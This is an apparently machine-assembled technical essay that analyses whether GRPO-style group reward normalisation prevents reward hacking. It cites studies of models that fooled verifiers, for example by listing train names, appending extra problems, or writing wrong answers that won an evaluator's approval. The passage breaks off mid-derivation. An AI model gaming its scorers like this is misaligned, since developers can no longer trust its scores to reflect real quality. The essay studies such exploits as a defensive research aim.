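# Normalising rewards within groups of sampled responses as a defence against reward hacking in language models

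## How group-based training turns scores into updates

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of on texts to imitate. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scorer gives the response a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In group-based training, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm rescales their scores relative to one another before using them. Some researchers have proposed this rescaling as a defence against reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task any better. They reason that an extreme raw score brings no extra benefit once every group has the same scale.

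### The policy and its reward

Researchers call the model under training the policy. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A response is a sequence of these tokens, so the policy defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. The score that training raises is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the response's true quality, which developers usually cannot measure at scale. This score comes from one of three sources, and training has produced policies that exploit each of them.

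A rule-based verifier is a program that checks the response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) used about the simplest one possible, which gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Even a strict program can check the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so several models passed by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, because only a real rule would still work. GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The researchers also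 trained two models that differed only in the verifier. Under the label-checking verifier, a gap between apparent and real success opened midway through training and kept widening, while under the renaming verifier it stayed near zero. The puzzles come from a single benchmark, but the paired runs link the behaviour to the verifier rather than to a weakness in the model.

A reward model is a network trained to score responses, usually by fitting it to human preferences between pairs of answers. It can handle tasks for which nobody can write a checking program, but its errors are harder to foresee. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy learned to append a second problem to its response. The reward model then graded the appended problem instead of the assigned one and gave perfect scores of 1.0, while accuracy on test questions fell to nearly zero. In another run from the same paper, the reward was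 the fraction of solution steps marked correct, and the policy learned to write its whole solution as one step, which scored one out of one.

An intrinsic reward comes from the policy's own outputs or probabilities, so it needs no outside check. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides such rewards into those based on certainty, which favour responses the model gives with confidence, and those based on agreement, which favour the answer that most of its samples share. A model can also grade itself in words, as in the self-evaluation experiment of *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where solutions earned reward according to the answers an evaluator gave to questions about them. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off. When the researchers trained far past that point, the policy learned to write wrong solutions that drew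 a "Yes" from the evaluator, and accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

Both exploits succeeded with ordinary scores. The list of train names received the same pass as a real rule, and the appended problem received the same 1.0 that a good solution would have.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

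Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J^*(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

The proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders, so moving from the first to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

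In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning just the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. This pair of rewards is hackable because the two rewards rank these options in opposite orders. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no two choices of rooms are reversed in this way, so an incomplete proxy is sometimes harmless.

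A language model acts at random when it samples its words. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies that can act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Multiplying the proxy reward by a fixed positive number doesn't help, because every comparison between policies stays the same.

The definition is deliberately strict, since a single possible bad trade counts whether or not training would find it. From here on, reward hacking has a narrower meaning, which is that the proxy reward rises during a training run while the true quality stays flat or falls. Often both rise together before they diverge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap grows along predictable curves as optimisation gets stronger, so how much training changes the policy matters as well as which scorer it uses.

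### One step of GRPO

The standard group-based algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to save memory and computation. It modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average score as the estimate instead. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

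A step begins with sampling. For each prompt $q$ the current policy writes a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, while smaller experiments make do with seven or eight. The scorer then gives each response a reward $r_i$. From these the algorithm computes an advantage for each response, the number that says how strongly, and in which direction, to change its probability:

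$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose a group of eight contains one correct response, with reward 1, and seven wrong ones, with reward 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct response gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. The standard deviation is then zero, so implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

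Every token of a response receives that response's advantage. For each token the algorithm works out the direction in which to change the model's parameters so as to raise the logarithm of the token's probability, and multiplies that direction by the advantage. The basic update is the mean, over the whole group, of what each response contributes, and response $o_i$ contributes

$$\hat A_i \times \text{avg}_t\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})\bigr],$$

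where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\text{avg}_t$ for the sum over the response's tokens divided by their number. The raw reward appears nowhere in this expression. It affects the update only through the advantage, which is why rescaling looks like a promising place for a defence.

GRPO also restrains changes to the policy through ratio clipping, a technique from PPO. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so a training run may make several updates from one batch. For each token, the algorithm tracks the ratio of its probability under the changing policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. A token stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$ in a response with a positive advantage, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ in one with a negative advantage.

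Clipping acts on the ratio between the current policy's token probabilities and those of the policy that sampled the batch. The policy can therefore still drift far from the reference policy over many batches, although *DeepTool* (2026) describes clipping as a guard against this. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token whose probability rises by the full 20% in each of ten batches ends up about six times as likely as it began. When a run makes only one update per batch, as *DeepSeekMath* did, the ratio is exactly 1 at the moment of the update and clipping has no effect.

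The second restraint is the KL penalty, a cost on the policy's divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only when they are identical. GRPO estimates it token by token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

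multiplies it by a coefficient $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the objective. Unlike the clipping ratio, this cost accumulates: a policy that has moved a long way in many small steps pays for the whole distance. The reference must stay put for that to hold, though, and in the iterative version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* also tried, each round replaces the reference with the current policy.

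PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out. GRPO's penalty therefore does not affect the group's mean or standard deviation, and normalisation does not rescale it.

Many recent runs leave the penalty out. *DeepSeekMath* applied it with $\beta$ set to 0.04, but *AgentMath* and *DeepTool* both trained without it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the usual reason for omitting it. A reward model is accurate only for text resembling its training data, so the policy should stay near that text, while a rule-based verifier has no such limit. This argument is sound with respect to distance from training data, but the train puzzles show that a verifier can have a loophole from the outset, and a policy trained without the penalty is more likely to find it.

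### The version without division

The same work proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation. What remains is the mean-only advantage,

$$\hat A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

The objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it gives prompts unequal weight. In the group with one correct response out of eight, division multiplies every advantage by about 3. In a group split four to four, where the standard deviation is 0.5, it multiplies them by 2. Prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails therefore count for more than prompts it solves about half the time. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length, because that division gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

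DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, has since made the first of these changes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still calls its algorithm GRPO and describes normalising rewards within each group, but its formula only subtracts the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name whether a given run rescales its scores, and have to check the formula. This matters for the proposed defence because a mean-only advantage grows in proportion to the raw score and does not limit the effect of an extreme one.

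### Two places to normalise

Training often combines several rewards. For reasoning tasks *DeepSeek-V3.2* used a rule-based reward for the outcome, a penalty on length and a reward for keeping to one language. Normalisation can then act on the total, as in ordinary GRPO, or on each reward separately before the addition. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, set the two forms side by side. The second, known as MO-GRPO, computes

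$$\hat A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k},$$

where $k$ runs over the $K$ rewards and each has its own mean and standard deviation within the group.

In this made-up example, four responses each receive a correctness score of 0 or 1 and a learned style score with no upper limit. Reward hacking has inflated response D's style score.

| Response | Correctness | Style score | Advantage if the total is normalised | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
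|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.56 | 0.42 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −0.56 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.62 | −1.58 |
| D | 0 | 40 | 1.73 | 0.73 |

When the algorithm normalises only the total, the style score far outweighs correctness, and the two correct responses, A and B, lose probability almost as fast as C, which is plainly wrong. Normalising each reward first fixes this, so A and B gain probability. It also caps D's advantage, which would still be 0.73 in the last column if its style score were 4,000 instead of 40. The proposed defence relies on this cap. However, D is wrong and still has the highest advantage in both columns, so the update favours it most under either method.

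The table covers a single step, and a training run may take thousands. Each step samples new groups from the updated policy and compares them with new averages, so a response that was exceptional early in training can become typical, and later responses must score higher to stand out. Small preferences can add up over many steps. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the growing use of goblins in its models' metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score outputs mentioning goblins or gremlins above other outputs for the same problem. A group-based advantage measures this kind of difference between responses to one prompt, whatever the size of the raw scores. The question for the defence is whether normalisation, in either place, can stop a policy from pushing a score to its extreme over a whole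 run, or whether it only limits how much one step can contribute.

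## What z-score, min-max and rank normalisation do to a group of scores

Normalisation replaces each raw score with a number that depends on how it compares with the other scores in its group. Write $r_1,\dots,r_G$ for the scores, $\bar r$ for their mean and $s$ for their standard deviation. The z-score is the advantage that GRPO already computes:

$$z_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}.$$

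Min-max normalisation measures how far a score lies along the way from the lowest to the highest:

$$u_i=\frac{r_i-\min_j r_j}{\max_j r_j-\min_j r_j}.$$

Rank normalisation sorts the responses from worst to best, numbers them from 0 to $G-1$ and keeps only that number. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, place the ranks evenly between −1 and 1:

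$$v_i=2\,\frac{\text{rank}_i}{G-1}-1.$$

Two responses hardly ever tie when the reward is based on the size of the gradient each one produces, but ties are common when a grader gives whole-number marks. In rank normalisation, tied responses should share the average of their ranks, because otherwise the sorting order decides which one earns more.

In an example group, eight responses have the scores 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 and 23. Their mean is 20.5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 18, so the variance is 18/8 = 2.25 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The range is 5.

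| Score | Score plus 10, then times 10 | Z-score | Min-max | Rank value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 280 | −1.67 | 0 | −1 |
| 19 | 290 | −1.00 | 0.2 | −0.71 |
| 20 (two responses) | 300 | −0.33 | 0.4 | −0.29 |
| 21 (two responses) | 310 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 22 | 320 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 23 | 330 | 1.67 | 1 | 1 |

### Shifting and stretching the scores

The last three columns are the same for the original and transformed scores. Adding 10 to every score moves the mean from 20.5 to 30.5 and leaves the standard deviation at 1.5. Multiplying by 10 then gives a mean of 305 and a standard deviation of 15, so the lowest score still has a z-score of (280 − 305)/15 = −1.67. The range is now 50, and the second-lowest score still has a min-max value of 10/50 = 0.2.

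The general proof takes one line, and *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives it for z-scores. Replace every $r_i$ by $ar_i+b$ with $a>0$. The mean becomes $a\bar r+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $as$, so

$$\frac{(ar_i+b)-(a\bar r+b)}{as}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

The same cancellation works for min-max, with the minimum in place of the mean and the range in place of the standard deviation. Ranks stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order, such as taking logarithms of positive scores. A negative $a$ reverses the order, so each z-score changes sign and each min-max value $u$ becomes $1-u$.

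In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this property in a working training system. They took groups of already graded responses, changed the scores in three ways (for example, by tripling them and subtracting 2) and recomputed the updates. The cosine similarity between the old and new updates was at least 0.9995, where 1 means an identical direction. Algebraically, it should be exactly 1, and Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical error.

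Halving a sole reward to make training gentler therefore has no effect under GRPO. Anything that all members of a group share also cancels, which sometimes discards information. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on sets of near-identical photographs that need different answers. They wanted a correct answer to count for more when the model also solved the other photographs in the set, so they multiplied all the advantages for one photograph by a common weight. Dividing by that photograph's own standard deviation would have cancelled the weight, so they divided by the root mean square of all the advantages in the training batch, which keeps the ratios between groups.

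Subtracting the mean can erase information too. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that include a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. In a group of two, each response differs from the other by the same amount, so both get the same bonus and subtracting the mean removes it. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to survey questions. With two samples per question, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error against the human answers rose from 0.20 to 0.49. An otherwise identical run that credited each response with its effect on the whole group's reward reduced the error to 0.08. Neither run divided by the standard deviation, so the subtraction alone accounts for the difference.

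### Order, gaps and limits

All three operations keep the order of the scores, so a response that wrongly scores higher than another still does so after normalisation. Z-scores and min-max values also keep the relative sizes of the gaps, which ranks discard. In the example, the gap between 18 and 19 is half the gap between 19 and 21, and it is still half in both columns.

Raising the top score from 23 to 24 changes the z-scores and min-max values of other responses, but no rank values. The mean rises to 20.63 and the standard deviation to 1.73, so the z-score of the two responses that scored 21 drops from 0.33 to 0.22, and their min-max value falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Huang and colleagues saw this effect in practice when they had the same grader score the same responses twice. When the two scores for one response differed, the advantages of the whole group shifted. With a noisy scorer, normalisation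 therefore spreads each error to responses that the scorer judged consistently.

Two facts determine how large a z-score can get. The z-scores of a group sum to zero, because differences from the mean always do. Their squares sum to $G$, because the squared differences sum to $Gs^2$ and dividing each difference by $s$ divides that sum by $s^2$. In the example, the squares are 2.78 twice, 1 twice and 0.11 four times, which add up to 8.

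Now single out one response with z-score $z$. The other $G-1$ z-scores must sum to $-z$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at $-z/(G-1)$ each. That smallest sum is $z^2/(G-1)$, so

$$G\;\ge\; z^2+\frac{z^2}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,z^2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad |z|\le\sqrt{G-1}.$$

For a group of eight, the limit is 2.65. The single correct response in the previous section had this advantage because the seven wrong responses all had the same score. For a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, the limit is 7.94. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit and shows that a single score's advantage approaches it as that score moves away from the rest.

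Some programs compute the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared distances by $G-1$ instead of $G$. Every z-score then shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$, and the largest possible z-score becomes $(G-1)/\sqrt G$, which is 2.47 for eight responses.

Ranks give a tighter limit on the advantage. If GRPO computes z-scores from ranks and there are no ties, the highest possible advantage is $\sqrt{3(G-1)/(G+1)}$, which is 1.53 for a group of eight and below 1.74 for any group size.

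### What the subtraction does and what the division does

A z-score subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. When each reward depends only on its own response, only the division changes what training aims for. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the group mean is nearly the same as comparing each response with the average of the others. In the example, the top score exceeds the average of the other seven, 20.14, by 2.86. Multiplying by 7/8 gives 2.5, its distance from the mean of all eight. This factor is the same for every response, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. The average of the other responses is independent of the response being compared, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged.

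Dividing by the group's standard deviation is mostly harmless for a single prompt. According to *SocialRL* (2026), which analyses training on conversations, it multiplies the expected update by a positive constant and leaves the direction unchanged, up to an error that shrinks as the group grows. But it changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others, which was the objection behind Dr. GRPO.

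Bay and Yearick work out the size of the update for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The update for that prompt points from the average wrong response towards the average correct one. GRPO multiplies this direction by the standard deviation, and Dr. GRPO multiplies it by the standard deviation squared. With one correct response in eight, the multipliers are 0.33 for GRPO and 0.11 for Dr. GRPO. With four correct, they are 0.5 and 0.25.

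Groups still contribute unequally after normalisation. The squared advantages have the same sum in both groups, but the evenly split group gets the larger multiplier. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the difference from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 1.5. In large groups, training with the mean-only advantage follows the gradient of the success rate $p$, while training with the z-score follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The slope of this function is the weight the z-score gives a prompt relative to the mean-only advantage, and it rises from 2 at a success rate of 50% to 4.6 at 5%.

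### Normalising twice

Developers often normalise a reward to protect it from hacking before passing it to GRPO, but this usually has no effect because GRPO then computes its own z-scores.

Consider min-max after z-score. The z-score subtracts a number from every score and divides by a positive number, so it is itself a transformation of the form $ar_i+b$, with $a=1/s$ and $b=-\bar r/s$. Min-max values do not change under such a transformation. Therefore

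$$\text{minmax}(\text{zscore}(r))=\text{minmax}(r).$$

The argument also runs the other way. Min-max has the form $ar_i+b$ with $a$ equal to one divided by the range, and z-scores do not change under it:

$$\text{zscore}(\text{minmax}(r))=\text{zscore}(r).$$

Both hold in the example. The z-scores run from −1.67 to 1.67, a range of 3.33, and the second-lowest is 0.67 above the lowest, or 0.2 of the range. The min-max values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the lowest has a z-score of (0 − 0.5)/0.3 = −1.67.

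Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Know When to Explore*, noticed early on that the policy exploited a measure of its own certainty. To prevent extreme values, they computed z-scores of this measure within each group of 16 and then applied min-max. By the first identity, min-max alone would have given the same numbers.

The min-max step mattered because certainty was only part of the reward. The total reward was a correctness reward of 0 or 1, plus 0.05 times the certainty on easy prompts or minus the same amount on hard ones. After min-max, the certainty term can change the total by at most 0.05, so a correct answer always outscores a wrong one. With raw certainties, a difference of more than 20 between two responses would have outweighed correctness. If certainty had been the only reward, GRPO's z-score would have cancelled the rescaling, and the policy would have received the same updates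 as without it.

A developer who uses Dr. GRPO's formula, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, still rescales every group if the scores are min-max normalised first. In the example, this gives advantages of −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which are 0.3 times the z-scores. Min-max divides by the range instead of the standard deviation, and in any group of eight the range is between 2 and 4 standard deviations, so the advantages are always between 0.25 and 0.5 times the z-scores.

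The identities require a first step that only shifts and stretches the scores, but ranking also spaces them evenly. Wen and colleagues rank their scores and then apply GRPO's z-score, so every group of eight without ties receives the same eight advantages: ±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53. Stretching the ranks to run from −1 to 1 does not change these numbers. Wen and colleagues introduced ranking partly because their raw scores differ in scale from prompt to prompt, but the z-score alone would have corrected that.

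The softmax is another such case. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive values that sum to 1. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) replaces the z-score with $A_i=Gw_i-1$, where $w_i$ is the softmax value for response $i$ after every score is divided by a constant $\tau$. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these advantages either, but multiplying every score by 10 does. With $\tau=1$, the multiplication raises the advantage of the best response in the example from 3.54 to 7.00, and each of the others gets about −1.

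Dividing the scores by their standard deviation before the softmax removes this dependence on scale. *SCARL* (2026) does this for the log-probabilities that a policy assigns to its own responses, because their spread varies by orders of magnitude between models and stages of training. It then uses the softmax weights to enlarge or shrink the advantages from another reward. The weights are always positive, so they cannot turn a penalty into a reward.

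### No spread, tiny spread and groups of two

If all scores in a group are equal, the min-max formula divides zero by zero, as does the z-score without its small constant. Any single value can replace all the undefined results, since GRPO later subtracts the mean. Integer ranks are more dangerous because sorting eight identical scores still numbers them from 0 to 7, so the responses get different advantages even though their scores don't distinguish them.

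Groups in which every response gets the same reward are common when rewards are 0 or 1. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ responses get the same reward with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is 0.8% at a success rate of 50% and 66% at a success rate of 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems with known solution rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would have no spread. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

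Because of the small constant, rescaling the scores can also change the z-scores. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, used a framework that adds $10^{-6}$ to the standard deviation. For the eight example scores, this changes each z-score by less than one part in a million. If every score were a million times smaller, the standard deviation would be $1.5\times10^{-6}$ and the denominator $2.5\times10^{-6}$, and the highest z-score would fall from 1.67 to 1.00. The constant's position also matters. Li, Tian and colleagues add it to the variance, under the square root, where $10^{-6}$ has about the same effect as a standard deviation of $10^{-3}$.

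Applying min-max before the z-score removes even the weak damping of tiny differences that comes from adding a small constant to the standard deviation. In a group of eight, the standard deviation of min-max values is always between 0.25 and 0.5, so a constant of $10^{-6}$ has almost no effect, even when the raw scores differed only in the ninth decimal place.

With just two responses, the mean lies halfway between the scores and each score is one standard deviation away from it. The z-scores are therefore 1 and −1 whether the scores were 20 and 21 or 20 and 2,000. Gao and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the sign of the difference. Min-max and ranking also preserve only which response scored higher, so applying GRPO's z-score after either one gives the same 1 and −1. The mean-only advantage has a magnitude of half the difference, which is 0.5 in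 the first case and 990 in the second.

### Which scores count as one group

The formulas so far take the group as given, but in many systems the developer chooses which scores to pool. Lin and colleagues tested two choices with the same data and the same reward. One of their sets has three photographs that differ only in whether a woman is holding up a smartphone, a calculator or a television remote. A policy that ignores this detail answers "smartphone" every time. If each photograph has its own group, all the scores in a group are equal and every guess gets an advantage of zero. If all three photographs share a group, a third of the scores are 1 and the rest are 0, so each correct guess gets an advantage of 1.41.

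Lin and colleagues then measured how often the trained models solved whole sets. GRPO reached 59.3% with separate groups and 52.6% with pooled groups. Their own method, which keeps the groups separate and adds the weight for solving the other photographs, reached 63.3%. Pooling lowered GRPO's rate by almost seven points here because it compared responses to different inputs, so a guess on an easy case looked good.

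Tasks with many steps raise the same issue. *SocialRL* describes a form of GRPO for conversations that pools the rewards of all turns, so $G$ conversations of $M$ turns form a group of $GM$ values. The advantage of a turn is a discounted sum of the normalised rewards from that turn onwards. The limit of $\sqrt{GM-1}$ applies to each normalised reward, but the sum can exceed it.

Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks, with four attempts per task and up to 50 steps per attempt. The software treated each step as a separate sample, so it computed the mean and standard deviation over up to 200 values instead of the stated group size of four. With the sample standard deviation, this can raise the limit on the size of an advantage from 1.5 to about 14. Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9 in size, which normalising over the four attempts could not have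 produced.

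## The argument that normalisation removes the incentive to exploit

The clearest version of the proposed defence is in an appendix to *Know When to Explore*, Li and colleagues' paper on their training method, DACE (difficulty-aware certainty-guided exploration). Their model had exploited the certainty reward, so they applied z-scores and then min-max scaling to that reward to stop it from "simply outputting extreme log-probabilities".

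### How DACE uses certainty

DACE rewards certainty on easy prompts and penalises it on hard ones, in both cases with a weight of 0.05. The reasoning is that when a model usually solves a problem, its more certain responses tend to be shorter and more direct. When it usually fails, its more certain responses often repeat a familiar mistake, and a less certain one may be a new approach. A prompt counts as hard if more than 40% of the group's responses are wrong, which means at least seven in a group of 16, and as easy otherwise.

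Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on mathematics problems without a KL penalty, and compared DACE with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy rose from 15.9% to 17.2% on AIME25 and from 14.6% to 17.5% on AIME24, two sets of American competition problems. On MATH-500, a broader and easier set, it fell from 82.1% to 81.9%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 1.3-point gain on AIME25 is less than half a problem.

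These results do not show whether normalisation stopped the exploitation, because the paper has no ablation of it. Li and colleagues varied the difficulty threshold and the weight, but reported no run with raw certainty values. The most informative run, which by their account rewarded certainty on every prompt, averaged 45.4% over four benchmarks, against 45.9% for GRPO, so the policy did not collapse. But this run also had a correctness reward, which counted for far more than certainty. Only a comparison with raw values could show whether normalisation or the correctness reward prevented a collapse.

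The paper's equations also conflict with its prose. The printed formula defines certainty as the negative average log-probability of a response's tokens, so a response whose tokens each have probability 0.9 gets 0.11, and one whose tokens each have probability 0.5 gets 0.69. The less certain response gets the higher value, but the prose describes the opposite. Similarly, a threshold of 0 makes every prompt with at least one failure hard under the printed equation, but the text describes this setting as treating every prompt as easy. If the code followed both equations literally, the main run rewarded certainty on hard prompts and penalised it on easy ones. The paper does not make clear which version produced the results.

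### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the defence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A policy exploits a score by raising its level.
2. A normalised score ignores the level.
3. Exploitation therefore earns nothing.

Suppose four responses have certainty values of 10, 11, 12 and 13. Later in training, the policy is more confident, and four new responses have values of 20, 21, 22 and 23. Min-max normalisation gives 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 both times, so the extra confidence seems to have brought no reward.

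*ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about a method that gives each token its own advantage. The method starts from the response's GRPO advantage and adds a signal that depends on how uncertain the model was at that token and how much more probable the token has become since training began. It then normalises all the token advantages in a group to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The paper states that this prevents reward hacking because the total is fixed. If the policy inflated one token's advantage, the other tokens in the group would together lose the same amount, so the policy could redistribute credit but not increase the total without bound.

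### The level was never the incentive

Normalisation removes the effect of the scores' overall level, but so do simpler methods. GRPO treats each score as a fixed number when it computes an update. It uses the scores to determine which responses should become more probable, and does not calculate how a change in the parameters would alter the score of a given response. Adding 10 to every score cannot make every response more probable, because the probabilities must sum to 1. The expected update stays the same even if the algorithm subtracts no baseline, and subtracting the group mean cancels the 10 exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation or applying min-max therefore adds no protection against a change in level.

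Training acts on the differences between responses in the same group, so it is a mistake to claim that a policy exploits a score by raising its level. In the first group above, the update makes the response with certainty 13 more probable and the one with certainty 10 less probable. The next group comes from the updated policy, so its values tend to be higher, and the update again favours the most certain response. After enough rounds, the values have risen from the low teens to the low twenties, although no comparison took the level into account. The average min-max value was 0.5 in both groups, so a developer who plotted only the normalised reward would see a flat line.

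Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about learned reward models in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. Within a group, GRPO's advantage always increases with the score, so if a single-number reward model scores an exploit above a better response, the gradient favours the exploit. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct against such a reward model, using ordinary GRPO, which includes z-scores, with a small KL penalty. A stronger model then judged the policy's answers against reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The policy's length-corrected win rate peaked before the third epoch (pass through the training prompts) and had fallen to 41.9% by the end of that epoch. They attribute the decline to the policy pursuing whichever quality the reward model was most sensitive to. They did not isolate that cause, but the run shows that z-scores do not guarantee stable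 quality, even with a small KL penalty.

A weaker version of the argument is that an extreme exploit gets no larger an advantage than a mild one. This is roughly true when the two occur in separate groups, because a lone high score gets the same z-score whatever its size. It is false when both occur in the same group. Suppose six honest responses score 0, a mild exploit scores 1 and an extreme exploit scores 10. The mean is 1.375 and the standard deviation is 3.28, so the extreme exploit gets an advantage of 2.63 and the mild one gets −0.11. The update pushes the policy away from the mild exploit and towards the extreme one.

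Normalisation cannot do better, because it works only with the scores. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *STAR-GRPO* that any distribution of scores could have come from either an honest policy or an exploiting policy with lower true quality, so no test that uses only those scores can reliably tell the two apart. They therefore score each response in two ways and give it less influence when the first score is suspiciously higher than the second. They also proved that this comparison does not help if an exploit raises both scores by the same amount.

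DACE contains a second measure that does remove an incentive. Li and colleagues found that the policy had begun to write Python code in its solutions to reach the answer, which they counted as exploiting the verifier. They gave zero reward to any solution containing executable code, so a correct solution with code now earned less than one without it, where before the two had earned the same. Someone had to identify the exploit before this rule could be written, and the rule changed the order of the scores, which normalisation does not do.

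### Why a zero sum does not help

In an ordinary GRPO group, the advantages sum to zero whether training is going well or badly. A lone exploit among seven low-scoring responses gets the same advantage as a lone correct answer would. If the zero sum prevented the policy from learning exploits, it would also prevent the policy from learning correct answers.

*ERPO* proves that the policy can only move credit from some tokens to others, but that is enough for reward hacking. A policy's probabilities sum to 1, so any change in behaviour, good or bad, moves probability from some responses to others.

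Gao and colleagues describe the zero sum as a tournament, in which each response's score is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. When rewards depend on the whole group, a response can also raise its score by lowering the others' rewards. DACE's certainty reward allows this, because a very certain response stretches the range and so lowers the min-max values of the others. The effect is weak in large groups. In a group of 16 under the mean-only advantage, lowering the others' total reward by one point raises a response's advantage only one-fifteenth as much as raising its own reward by one point.

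The experiments in *ERPO* cannot test the claim either. Yu and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, whose response advantages also sum to zero, and measured accuracy, response length and output variety. Average accuracy for the 7B model was 20.7% with ERPO and 19.4% with GRPO. As another safeguard, ERPO reverses the token signal in responses with a negative advantage, so that confident steps towards a wrong answer lose credit. This relies on a verifier that recognises wrong answers, so it would not penalise an exploit that the verifier accepts.

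### A policy with two behaviours

A simple case shows how strongly each kind of advantage pushes a policy towards an exploit. For one prompt, the policy exploits the scorer with probability $p$ and answers honestly with probability $1-p$. Honest answers score $c$ and exploits score $c+d$, so $d$ is the exploit's lead. One parameter $z$, called the logit, controls the choice through

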